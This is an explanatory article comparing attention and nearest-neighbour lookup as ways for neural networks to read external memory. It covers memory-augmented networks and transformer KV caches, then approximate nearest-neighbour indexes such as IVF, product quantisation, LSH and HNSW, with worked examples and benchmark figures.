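# Attention versus nearest-neighbour lookup for reading a neural network's external memory

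## What a neural network's external memory is and two ways to read it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and what the network learns from its training data is spread across them. An external memory is a collection of vectors (lists of numbers) stored outside the weights. The network reads it while running by comparing a vector of its own with the stored ones. The two main ways to do this are attention, which returns an average of everything in the memory, weighted towards the closest matches, and nearest-neighbour lookup, which returns only the few closest matches. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use attention to read the text in front of them, and many also use nearest-neighbour lookup to draw on large document collections.

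### Why keep information outside the weights

One argument for a separate memory is that it recalls facts more precisely. Recurrent neural networks read a text one word at a time and compress everything they have read into a running summary. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) argued in *Memory Networks* that this summary is too small and too jumbled to recall particular facts. To test this, they used a simple simulation to generate stories in which four characters walk between five rooms, picking up and dropping three objects, and then asked questions such as where the milk is now. On the hardest version, a plain recurrent network got 17.8% of the answers right, and an LSTM, a recurrent design with better retention, got 29.0%. A memory network that stored every sentence separately, kept track of the order in which sentences were stored and fetched two per question got 99.9%. The comparison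 is a little unfair, since the researchers labelled the relevant sentences in the training data and recurrent networks cannot easily use such labels, but the gap is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

Another reason to use an external memory is that it can grow without adding parameters. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* that an LSTM's parameter count, by contrast, grows with the square of the size of its memory.

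Facts also change, and a language model with all its knowledge in its weights cannot easily expand or revise it. There is also no simple way to see where the model's answers came from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave these limitations as their reason for attaching a document collection to a language model. An operator can then replace the documents, and a user can inspect the passages behind an answer.

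### Slots, queries and the two reads

Each stored item is a slot, which usually has a key and a value. The key is the vector the network matches on, and the value is the content the slot returns. Some designs use one vector for both. To read, the network produces another vector, the query, and computes a similarity score between the query and each key. The most common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

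Call the query q, and suppose the memory has N slots with keys x₁ to x_N and values v₁ to v_N. The score of slot i is sᵢ = q · xᵢ. Attention turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates every score, so that all of them become positive, and then divides by the total, so that they sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The attention read is the average of the values under these weights, with the sum running over all N slots:

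r = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match.

Nearest-neighbour lookup starts from the same scores and skips the averaging. For a small number k, which the designer picks, it finds

C = the k slots with the highest sᵢ

and returns the values vᵢ for the slots in C.

This example uses a memory with four slots, small enough to work through by hand. The query is (1, 2), T is 1, and the slots have the keys and values below. The values here are single numbers, but in a real network they would be vectors or pieces of text.

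| Slot | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.831 | 10 | 8.31 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.112 | 20 | 2.25 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.041 | 30 | 1.24 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.015 | 40 | 0.61 |
| Total | | | 65.71 | 1 | | 12.41 |

The attention read returns about 12.41, while a top-1 lookup returns 10. A hybrid that applies a softmax to only the two best slots gives them weights of 0.881 and 0.119 and returns 11.19.

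The attention read returns 12.41, which is not a value stored in the memory. This would make it useless if the values were telephone numbers. If they are vectors that a later layer of the network can interpret, a blend dominated by slot 1 may do no harm, and it may help when the answer depends on several slots.

Lowering the temperature T moves the attention read towards the lookup's answer, and raising it moves the read away. At T = 0.5 the first slot's weight rises to 0.979 and the read falls to 10.24. At T = 2 the weight drops to 0.579 and the read climbs to 17.07. As T approaches zero, the read approaches the top-1 answer, provided no two slots tie for first place. In *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), the network outputs a "key strength" that multiplies the scores, which amounts to choosing 1/T at each read. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and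 colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and fixed T at the square root of the key's length, which was 8 for its 64-number keys. Dot products between long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where training makes little progress.

The network is trained by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient records how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only on parts of the network where a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. Attention meets this condition, but top-1 lookup does not. If slot 2's score rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the attention read moves from 12.41 to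 12.50, while the top-1 lookup still returns 10. The lookup's result doesn't change until slot 2's score passes 4, when it jumps to 20. The gradient through the choice of slot is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so it provides no information about how to improve the network's query.

### A small matrix and a large store

Memories come in two very different sizes. The smaller kind, a memory matrix, is a set of slots that sits in the processor's fast memory, and the network reads all of it at every step. The most familiar example today is a transformer's context, the text the model is currently working on. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer computes a key and a value for every token. As the model writes, it keeps these in a KV cache and attends to them again for each new token. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues,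 2026) describes this as a working memory limited by the context window, the longest text the model can take in.

An external store is a large collection of keys and values outside the model. The network searches it through an index, a data structure for finding close matches while examining few of the keys. Lewis and colleagues built their store from a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each, with one vector per passage. During training, their system used nearest-neighbour lookup to fetch the best 5 or 10 passages for each question, then passed the text to a transformer, which read it by attention.

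Stores can be much finer-grained than that, and much larger. A kNN datastore keeps one slot for every token position in a body of text. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) gives the size of such a store's files as (2d + 4)n bytes, which fits a key of d two-byte numbers and a four-byte value for each of n positions. Its datastore, built from English Wikipedia, took up 570 GiB. Keeping the text itself and a keyword index instead needed about 5 GiB.

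Context windows have grown a great deal, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists features of an external store that they still lack, including storage that persists between sessions and any means of deleting records or controlling access to them. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds that the model reprocesses every token in the window at every step, while a store requires processing only when the model fetches from it. In that paper's experiments on three families of tasks, failure set in abruptly once the facts a task needed spanned more text than the window could hold.

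Most practical systems for long-running assistants now keep recent material in the context and fetch older material from a store, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). The lookup then becomes the weak point. If it returns the wrong records, they distract the model, and if it misses the right ones, the system behaves as if it had never stored them.

Small memories are usually read with attention and large ones with nearest-neighbour lookup, but this pairing isn't required. Rae and colleagues used nearest-neighbour lookup on a memory matrix that the network was still writing to, and researchers have recently put entire document collections into a transformer's context to test whether attention can find the right document.

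### From 2014 to the present

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) traces nearest-neighbour memories to some of the earliest work on neural networks, by Steinbuch and Piske and by Taylor. In that work, a memory found the nearest stored inputs and the system then fitted a model to them. Modern work began in October 2014, when *Neural Turing Machines* and *Memory Networks* proposed opposite ways to read a memory.

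Graves and colleagues connected a controller network to a memory matrix and made every read and write "blurry", meaning that each one touched all the slots to varying degrees. This made the whole system trainable by gradient descent. Their experiments used 128 slots. Weston and colleagues read only the highest-scoring slot, and for harder questions used it to help choose a second. Their largest memory held 14 million statements. Gradients could not pass through the choice of slot, so they trained the system with labels that marked the right sentences.

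Researchers working on each approach soon borrowed from the other. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the hard choice in Memory Networks with a softmax, which let the model learn from questions and answers alone, without labels showing which memories to read. The labels had helped. Over 20 synthetic question-answering tasks with 1,000 training problems each, the softmax version averaged 12.6% errors and the version with labels averaged 6.7%. With 10,000 problems per task, the averages were closer, at 4.2% and 3.2%. The softmax version also read from a far smaller memory, the 50 most recent sentences.

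In 2016 two groups went in the other direction, adding nearest-neighbour search to memories that had used attention. Rae and colleagues built a network that read only 4 or 8 slots at a time. In *Hierarchical Memory Networks*, Chandar, Ahn and colleagues (2016) pointed out that soft reads take time proportional to the size of the memory and spread the gradient over too many slots, while hard reads are difficult to train. As a compromise, they used search to find the best K slots and took a softmax over those alone.

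The following year, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which replaced recurrence entirely with attention layers. Attention over a modest context became the standard way for a language model to read. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues brought lookup back at scale as a separate stage before the transformer. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning to Remember* that, besides reading, a memory system needs ways to decide what to store, when to update it and how to delete it, and that neither a long context nor a good retriever provides any of these.

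### Four questions for comparing the reads

The choice between attention and lookup turns on trainability, capacity, cost, and behaviour when the contents of the memory grow or change.

Attention is easier to train than nearest-neighbour lookup because the gradient reaches every slot. This advantage shrinks as the memory grows, since each slot's share of the gradient becomes tiny. A lookup can still learn from the slots it fetches, and a designer can supply labels or freeze part of the system. Lewis and colleagues, for example, kept their 21 million passage vectors fixed and trained only the query encoder and the answer generator.

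Capacity is the number of slots a read can handle before it stops picking out the right one. If the four-slot memory above gains 1,000 irrelevant slots that all score 0, the weight on slot 1 falls from 0.831 to about 0.051 and the attention read becomes mostly noise, an effect called attention dilution. The top-1 lookup still returns 10. But if the original four slots are joined by a single wrong slot with a score of 4.1, top-1 lookup returns the wrong value, while attention keeps a weight of 0.43 on the right slot. How well either read works depends largely on the margin, which is how far the right slot's score exceeds the others.

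Nearest-neighbour lookup usually needs less computation than attention to read a large memory, but the saving comes from using an index. Attention computes a score for every slot at every read. In a transformer, where every token reads all the others, the work grows with the square of the text's length. Rae and colleagues timed one training step with a million slots at 12 seconds for a Neural Turing Machine and 7 milliseconds for their network with an index. An exact lookup without an index also has to score every key, so it takes about as much computation as attention. The usual way to avoid that is an approximate index, which will sometimes miss a true nearest neighbour.

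In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how well attention works when the memory is larger in use than in training. They trained a small language model to find the relevant document among 256 in its context, then tested it on as many as 10,000. They compared it with a dense retriever built from the same base model. A dense retriever turns each passage and each query into one vector and ranks passages by similarity. The two performed about equally at 45,000 tokens. Near a million tokens, the attention-based model's performance collapsed, while the retriever's declined more gently. The two were level again only after changes to the attention mechanism itself.

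Stored vectors can also go out of date, because if training changes the weights of the network that produced them, they no longer match what it would produce now. Weston and colleagues noticed this problem in 2014 and avoided it by storing the original text and recomputing the vectors, which takes a lot of computation when the memory holds millions of items.

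## Reading by attention: every slot gets a weight

The Neural Turing Machine uses a neural network, called the controller, that reads from memory by attention and also determines what to write. At each time step, the controller takes in one piece of input and accesses a memory matrix through read heads and write heads. Each memory slot holds a single vector, which acts as both key and value.

### One time step of a Neural Turing Machine

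The controller sends each read head a query and a positive number β, the key strength, which is equivalent to 1/T. Graves and colleagues call the query a "key vector", the reverse of today's usage. The head scores every slot by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. These scores lie between −1 and 1, so β strongly affects how concentrated the weights are. Suppose one slot out of 128 matches the query perfectly and the rest score 0. The matching slot gets about 2% of the weight at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 10.

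The head then multiplies the scores by β, takes the softmax and returns the weighted average of the slots. A write head computes weights in the same way and uses them to change the memory. Besides its query, it receives an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each slot Mᵢ becomes

Mᵢ ← Mᵢ × (1 − wᵢ e) + wᵢ a

where the multiplication by the bracket goes number by number. An entry is wiped clean only if the slot's weight and the matching entry of e are both 1.

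Here is a step with three slots, where q = (1, 0), β = 5, e = (0.9, 0.9) and a = (0, 1). To keep the example short, the write head reuses the read head's weights, although it would normally have its own.

| Slot | Contents | Cosine score | Weight | Contents after the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.876 | (0.212, 0.876) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.118 | (0.536, 0.833) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.006 | (0, 1.001) |

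The read returns (0.947, 0.101), close to the contents of slot 1. The write mostly replaces slot 1, but it also alters the other two. Over many steps this leakage can corrupt the memory, so a trained network has to keep its attention weights sharp.

### Addresses, free slots and write order

Matching by content isn't enough for every task. A procedure that multiplies x by y has to work for any values of x and y, so it must find them by their location. So Graves and colleagues let each head move by position as well. A gate blends the new content weights with the head's weights from the previous step, and a shift can then move the result one slot in either direction. If the gate excludes the content weights and the shift is one slot at every step, the head moves through the memory in order.

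Shifts blur the weights. If a head puts 0.8 on the intended move and 0.1 on each neighbour, a focus on one slot spreads over three. The head then sharpens the weights by raising each to a power γ and rescaling them to sum to 1. With γ = 2, those three weights become 0.015, 0.970 and 0.015. In principle, content matching could do the work of shifts, since a slot could store its own address, but in the experiments some kinds of generalisation depended on having shifts built in.

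The Differentiable Neural Computer succeeded this design. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) noted that the older machine had no way to stop blocks of stored data from overlapping or to free a slot for reuse, and that it kept no record of write order once a head had jumped elsewhere.

The new network keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for each slot. It ranks the slots from least to most used and gives each one an allocation weight, equal to (1 − usage) multiplied by the usages of all the slots ranked before it. Three slots with usages of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 get weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0. After a read, the controller can free a slot by lowering its usage. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare this to the way an ordinary computer reallocates its memory. A separate table, the temporal link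 matrix, records the order in which the network wrote to the slots, so that a head can replay a sequence forwards or backwards.

To test this, the researchers gave a network 10 slots and a copying task with 50 vectors in all. The network freed each slot straight after reading it and reused the same few slots throughout. Ranking the slots breaks the smoothness that gradient descent needs, because the allocation weights jump when two slots swap places in the ranking. The researchers ignored these jumps when computing gradients and found that they didn't seem to matter.

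### The gradient of a softmax read

The result of a read by attention depends on what each slot returns and how well each slot matches the query. The read is r = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, so if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to r, the gradient with respect to the value vᵢ is wᵢ g.

The scores take one more step. Raising the score sᵢ raises slot i's own weight at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)/T and lowers every other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ/T. Multiplying these changes by the values and adding them up gives

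∂r/∂sᵢ = (wᵢ / T)(vᵢ − r)

and so the gradient of the loss L for the score is

∂L/∂sᵢ = (wᵢ / T) g · (vᵢ − r)

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) calls these two parts the direct value gradient and the routing feedback. Where one vector serves as both key and value, as in the Neural Turing Machine, its gradient is the sum of the two. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so every slot receives some of the gradient.

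In the four-slot example from the previous section, the read was 12.41. The formula gives its derivatives with respect to the four scores as −2.00, 0.85, 0.73 and 0.42. Suppose the correct output was 20, the value in slot 2. A training step lowers slot 1's score and raises slot 2's, although nobody has labelled slot 2 as the right one. It also raises the scores of slots 3 and 4, because their values of 30 and 40 pull the average up too. Training can't determine which slot holds the answer from one example. Over many examples with different contents, the slots that help by accident keep changing, while the match between question and answer stays the same. Such accidents are also rarer when the values are long vectors.

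*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that this update has the same form as a standard reinforcement learning update, which makes an action more likely if it does better than the current average. Here the action is reading a slot, which is compared with the current read.

The gradient passes from the scores to the query, then to the controller's weights. Writes consist of products and sums, so the gradient also passes back to the earlier steps that filled the slots. An error at step 40 can therefore change what the controller learns to store at step 3. This makes it possible to train the whole system end to end from examples of inputs and correct outputs.

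The weakness is the factor wᵢ in both formulas. Early in training the scores are nearly equal, so each weight is about 1/N. With a million slots, the right one gets about a millionth of the value gradient, and nearly all the rest goes to irrelevant slots.

Experiments on small synthetic tasks are consistent with this. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), attention began roughly uniform and the loss stayed flat at first, then fell abruptly as the model learned to attend to the right positions. The flat stretch grew multiplicatively with context length. When the researchers added a bias to the scores that favoured the right positions, this effect went away. I take that as decent evidence that finding the slots was the hard part, since the model could readily use them once the bias directed attention there.

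When one slot holds nearly all the weight, the score gradients vanish, even if it is the wrong slot. The read almost equals that slot's value, so vᵢ − r is close to zero, and every other slot has a weight close to zero. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out that the values keep changing as long as any error remains. Training can therefore end up adjusting the contents of a badly chosen slot instead of switching to another. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) describes the same effect, in which each value moves towards the queries that already read it.

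Attention makes training possible by sending gradients to every slot, but training can still be unreliable, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues found with End-to-End Memory Networks. They sometimes began training with the softmax removed from the memory layers and put it back once the loss on held-out data stopped falling. On the basic induction task, this cut the error from over 50% to 1.6%. Results still varied so much with the random starting weights that they trained each model 10 times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

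### Two costs that grow with the number of slots

Each head scores every slot at every step, so a sequence of 100 steps over 64,000 slots takes 6.4 million comparisons per head. Each blurry write then updates all 64,000 slots as well.

Attention also takes a lot of storage during training. Backpropagation through time runs the network over the whole sequence, then computes the gradients from the last step back to the first. For each step it needs the memory as it was at that step. Every write changes every slot a little, so a straightforward implementation saves a full copy of the memory at every step. For 100 steps, Rae and colleagues put the total at about 30 MiB with 64 slots and over 29 GiB with 64,000.

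The Differentiable Neural Computer also needs a link matrix with an entry for every pair of slots, or 262,144 entries for 512 slots. Most are close to zero, and in 2016 Graves and colleagues found that a sparse version worked about as well.

These networks are also slow regardless of size, because each query depends on what the network read at the previous step, so the steps have to run one after another. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, name this as a major obstacle to training such networks at scale.

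### What a small memory matrix could do

The first results came from memories of 128 slots with 20 numbers each. In the copy task, Graves and colleagues showed the network a sequence of random eight-bit vectors, which it then had to reproduce. They trained it on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors. It made very few mistakes at lengths of 30 and 50. At 120 it repeated one vector, so every later vector came one place late. An LSTM with nearly 80 times as many parameters stopped copying accurately soon after length 20.

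The researchers could see from the weights how the network did it. It wrote each vector to the next slot along, jumped back to the start by content, and then shifted along the slots to read them. Beyond 128 vectors the head wraps around and overwrites what it wrote earlier, which also explains the limit.

Associative recall is a better test of lookup. The network was given a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors (18 bits in total), then one item from the list, and had to produce the item that came next. It was trained on lists of 2 to 6 items. With a controller that had no recurrent memory, it was nearly perfect at 12 items, and at 15 its average loss was still under 1 bit per sequence. It stored a compressed summary of each item, found the matching summary by content, and shifted one slot to reach the answer.

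More recent work makes it less clear how much of this depended on similarity matching. Faria and Candido Junior built a numerically stable Neural Turing Machine and a simplified version that uses only shifts, without content matching. Both reached perfect accuracy on synthetic tasks in state tracking, memorisation and arithmetic, including at lengths not included in training. So moving along the slots seems to be enough for tasks like copying.

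The Differentiable Neural Computer, which had at most 512 slots, handled more complicated structures. After training on random graphs, it read a description of part of the London Underground and followed seven-step routes with 98.8% accuracy, but it found the shortest path between stations four steps apart only 55.3% of the time. A network trained with 256 slots could use extra ones without retraining, which let it handle larger graphs.

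### A transformer's context as a memory matrix

End-to-End Memory Networks are closer to today's models. They compute separate key and value vectors for each stored item, using two different embedding matrices, and they never erase. They also read several times in a row, and each read, or "hop", adds its result to the query, so the second search can depend on the first result. Given a question about where the milk was, the model first attended to the sentence in which John picked it up, and by the third hop to the one in which John moved to the hallway. On questions that needed two facts, the error was 62.0% with one hop and 15.6% with two.

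Sukhbaatar and colleagues also used the model to predict the next word, storing one previous word in each slot. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, seven hops over 200 slots gave a perplexity of 111, against 115 for the best recurrent networks. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The researchers warned that smooth reads might not scale to much larger memories.

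A transformer does much the same thing at each layer. Each token adds one slot to the layer's memory, and its query reads all the slots written so far, using softmax weights. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and the layer combines their results. Stacked layers correspond to hops, except that a transformer computes new keys and values at every layer from the previous layer's output.

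*Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (Tang and Xie, 2026) describes a transformer layer as a Differentiable Neural Computer whose controller keeps no state between steps and whose memory is write-once. Tang and Xie call the match exact, which slightly overstates it, because their proof scores each query against the stored values, while a real transformer scores it against separate keys. The general mapping still holds, and it also covers transformers that read a second, fixed memory, such as the sentence to translate in a translation system.

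If each slot is written only once, the memory at step t is the first t slots of the final memory, so training needs one set of keys and values per layer instead of a copy for each step. A layer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, because it has no state to carry forward. Each read must still score every slot written so far, and the number of slots grows with the text, so a 1,000-token text requires about half a million scores per head in each layer.

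The drawback is that the model can't revise its memory. A Differentiable Neural Computer can overwrite or free a slot, while a transformer that reads a correction keeps the old statement and the new one in separate slots and has to give the new one more weight. The slots are also temporary. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* that the KV cache disappears once the model has finished its answer.

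## Nearest-neighbour lookup: indexes, approximation and recall

An exact nearest-neighbour lookup scores every key, just as attention does. For a million keys of 1,024 numbers each, the scoring takes about a billion multiplications per query. The lookup skips only attention's weighted averaging of the million values.

A lookup takes much less compute than attention only if it skips most keys or scores compressed copies of them. Both methods need an index, which *LEANN* (2025) describes as the stored vectors plus a structure built over them, such as cluster assignments or links between neighbours. Building the structure takes time, so an index saves time overall only over many queries. *Fast-MWEM* (2026), a paper on releasing private data, gives the work for m queries over n keys as roughly n + m√n steps with an index and nm without one. For a thousand queries over a million keys, that is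 about 2 million steps instead of a billion.

Nearly all practical indexes are approximate, and recall@k measures their accuracy as the share of the k true nearest neighbours that the search returns. A search that finds nine of the ten true nearest neighbours has a recall@10 of 0.9.

### Turning the largest dot product into the shortest distance

Most indexes look for the key at the shortest distance from the query, but a network usually scores keys by dot product, and the two can disagree. The squared distance between a query q and a key x is

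‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 q · x

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The query's length is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the key's length does. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, which removes the problem. The keys inside a transformer usually vary in length.

The solution is to give each key one extra number, so that all of them end up equally long. Let M be the length of the longest key. Append √(M² − ‖x‖²) to each key x and 0 to the query. Every extended key x̃ then has a squared length of ‖x‖² + M² − ‖x‖² = M². The zero in the extended query q̃ cancels the extra number in the dot product, which is still q · x. The squared distance becomes

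‖q̃ − x̃‖² = ‖q‖² + M² − 2 q · x

Only the last term differs between keys, so the nearest extended key is the one with the largest dot product. Here is the effect on the four-slot memory from the first section, where the query is (1, 2) and M² is 5.

| Slot | Key | Score | Squared distance | Extended key | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 2) | 6 |
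| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | (1, 0, 2) | 8 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 10 | (2, −1, 0) | 10 |

Without the extra number, slots 1 and 2 tie for nearest even though slot 1 scores twice as high. Adding it makes the distances rank the slots in the same order as the scores.

*Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) first converted dot-product search into nearest-neighbour search by extending the vectors, but it added several numbers to each vector and the match was only approximate. *A Greedy Approach for Budgeted Maximum Inner Product Search* (2016) reviewed an already established exact version that adds only one number. The exact version can also make search faster. Hezel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings*, tested it on 256,000 vectors of varying length from a Llama language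 model. Their graph index took about 100 milliseconds to answer all the test queries by dot product, and 33 milliseconds after they extended the vectors.

### Clustering with probing

A clustering index, or inverted file (IVF), sorts the keys into groups in advance. The k-means algorithm picks a set of centre points, assigns each key to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its keys, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The index stores the centres and a list of each centre's keys.

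The search compares the query with every cluster centre, then opens, or probes, the lists of the few nearest centres and scores only the keys in those lists. With a million keys in 1,000 clusters and 10 probes, it makes 1,000 comparisons with centres and about 10,000 with keys, which is about 1.1% of the million comparisons that exact search needs.

For 10 probes, the search needs the fewest comparisons, around 6,300, with about 3,160 clusters (the square root of 10 × 1,000,000). But the 10 lists then contain only 0.3% of the keys instead of 1%, so the search is more likely to miss a nearest neighbour.

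A search that probes only the nearest clusters can miss a true neighbour just across a cluster boundary. Suppose two centres sit at 0 and 10 on a line, so the boundary is at 5. A query at 4.8 belongs to the first cluster. If the first cluster has a key at 4.0 and the second has one at 5.1, a search with one probe returns 4.0, although 5.1 is closer. More probes make such misses rarer, and probing every cluster makes the search exact.

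### Product quantisation

Product quantisation reduces the computation for each comparison and the memory needed to store the keys. A key of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes 4,096 bytes. The method cuts the key into 64 pieces of 16 numbers. For each of the 64 positions, k-means learns a codebook of 256 typical pieces, and the index replaces each piece of the key with the number of the nearest entry. A number from 0 to 255 fits in one byte, so the key shrinks to 64 bytes. A million keys go from 4.1 GB to 64 MB, plus about 1 MB for the codebooks.

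The query stays at full precision. The search cuts it into 64 pieces too, computes the dot product of each piece with all 256 entries in the matching codebook, and writes the results in a table. Building the table takes as many multiplications as 256 exact comparisons. The search can then score any key by adding 64 numbers from the table, where an exact comparison would need 1,024 multiplications.

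The scores are approximate because each piece has been rounded to a codebook entry. Two different keys with the same 64 codes get identical scores, and a rounding error can push the true nearest key below several others. Searching more thoroughly doesn't help, because the error is in the stored codes. Hezel and colleagues tested a different compression scheme that uses two bits per number, and recall@15 went no higher than 0.71 even when they compared every pair of codes. To get past the competition's target of 0.8, they used the codes to collect a larger set of candidates, 50 per query in one test, then rescored them with the original vectors.

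The same compression works on a transformer's keys. In *LOOKAT*, Karmore (2026) applied it to the first attention layer of GPT-2, an early language model, cutting each key from 128 bytes to 4. The layer's output kept a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original, but only 78% of the five most heavily weighted tokens stayed the same. The softmax depends on the gaps between scores as well as their ranking, so Karmore's claim that attention needs only the ranking isn't quite right, and the attention weights did drift a long way from the originals. Attention can tolerate some of this error because it blends slots, while a lookup that returns a few items has less room for error.

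Designers often combine product quantisation with clustering, a method called IVF-PQ. Clustering limits how many keys the search has to score. Product quantisation then encodes each key's difference from its cluster centre, which is smaller than the key itself, so rounding causes less error.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

Locality-sensitive hashing gives each key a short label that similar keys tend to share. A common version draws random directions and, for each one, records a 1 if its dot product with the key is positive and a 0 if not. Sixteen directions produce a 16-bit label, and keys with the same label go into the same bucket. The index keeps several tables of buckets, each with its own random directions. To answer a query, the search labels it the same way, opens the matching bucket in every table and scores the keys inside.

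The method misses a neighbour if, in every table, at least one direction separates it from the query. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180. If the nearest key is 30° from the query, the chance that all 16 bits match is (5/6)¹⁶, or about 5.4%. With 50 tables, the chance that the two share a bucket in at least one is 94%. An unrelated key at a right angle to the query matches all 16 of the query's bits one time in 65,536, so a million such keys add about 15 comparisons per table.

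Real neighbours are often much further away than 30°. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, encoded collections of user questions with MiniLM, a small text encoder, and found that the median cosine similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour was 0.553. At the corresponding angle of about 56°, the same 50 tables would find the neighbour only 12% of the time. Shorter labels would catch more neighbours but also put many more unrelated keys in each bucket.

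Learned labels can do better than random ones. In *NeuRoute*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) trained a small network to produce them. The network's output also shows which bits came close to flipping, and the search uses this to decide which neighbouring buckets to open next. Clusters inside each bucket narrow the search further. On a billion vectors, this method reached 90.3% recall@10 at 2,414 queries per second, 1.7 times as fast as a tuned IVF-PQ index of similar accuracy. Training the network and building the index took under an hour.

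### The layered neighbour graph

The hierarchical navigable small world graph, or HNSW, links each key to a few dozen others, mostly near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every key, and each layer above it contains a random sample of the layer below. If the sample is one in 16, an index of a million keys has about 62,500 on the second layer, 3,900 on the third and 240 on the fourth. The index stores the full-length vectors as well as the links.

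The search starts at an entry point on the top layer. It moves to whichever linked key is closest to the query and repeats this until no linked key is closer than the current one. Then it drops down a layer and continues from there. The sparse upper layers let it cross the whole collection in a few long jumps. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest keys found so far and explores their links, closest first, until every key still to be explored is further from the query than the furthest key on the list.

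The search misses a neighbour when it gets stuck in a local minimum. Suppose it reaches a key at distance 3 from the query, whose links lead only to keys at distances 4 and 6. The key at distance 6 links to the true nearest neighbour, at distance 1. A search that keeps only one key on its list stops at distance 3. With room for three, it also explores the key at distance 6 and finds the nearest neighbour. A longer list therefore raises recall but slows the search. No list length guarantees success, because there may be no path to the nearest neighbour.

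According to *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, 2026), HNSW is the most established graph index and the default in several widely used databases, including PostgreSQL and Elasticsearch.

### Recall, speed and memory

The table gives rough figures for a million keys of 1,024 numbers. The HNSW row is based on 32 links per key on the bottom layer, and the number of comparisons depends on the length of the candidate list.

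| Index | Work per query | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact search) | 1,000,000 comparisons | 4.1 GB |
| Clustering, 10 of 1,000 probed | 11,000 comparisons | 4.1 GB |
| Product quantisation | 64 million table lookups | 65 MB |
| Both combined (IVF-PQ) | 1,000 comparisons and 640,000 table lookups | about 75 MB |
| HNSW | typically a few thousand comparisons | 4.2 GB |

*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025), the main public benchmark of index speed, tested 22 index implementations on vectors from modern text and image encoders, using a single processor core and fetching 100 neighbours per query. On all 11 collections where the queries resembled the keys, the fastest index at 95% average recall was a graph that also used compressed vectors. Clustering indexes also did well, but hashing and tree-based indexes were much slower. On 770,000 news articles encoded as vectors of 1,024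 numbers, the fastest index answered about 4,000 queries a second at 90% recall.

Graphs are much slower to build. These are the build times on one core for 8.8 million web passages, also with vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each index uses the settings that gave the fastest queries at 95% recall.

| Implementation | Type | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Faiss IVF | Clustering | 7 minutes |
| Faiss IVF-PQ | Clustering and product quantisation | 9 minutes |
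| ScaNN | Clustering and quantisation | 1.5 hours |
| Glass | Graph with compressed vectors | 3.2 hours |
| FALCONN++ | Hashing | 7.8 hours |
| hnswlib | HNSW | 8.6 hours |

Using many cores probably widens the gap, because clustering is generally easier to run in parallel. Jääsaari and colleagues left out memory use because some implementations copy the vectors into the index and others don't. Keeping the index on disk can save memory. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026) describes on-disk IVF-PQ indexes over as many as 23.55 million vectors of 768 numbers, which would fill 67 GiB at full precision. The operating system loads only the parts that a search needs, so the search program never holds the full collection in memory.

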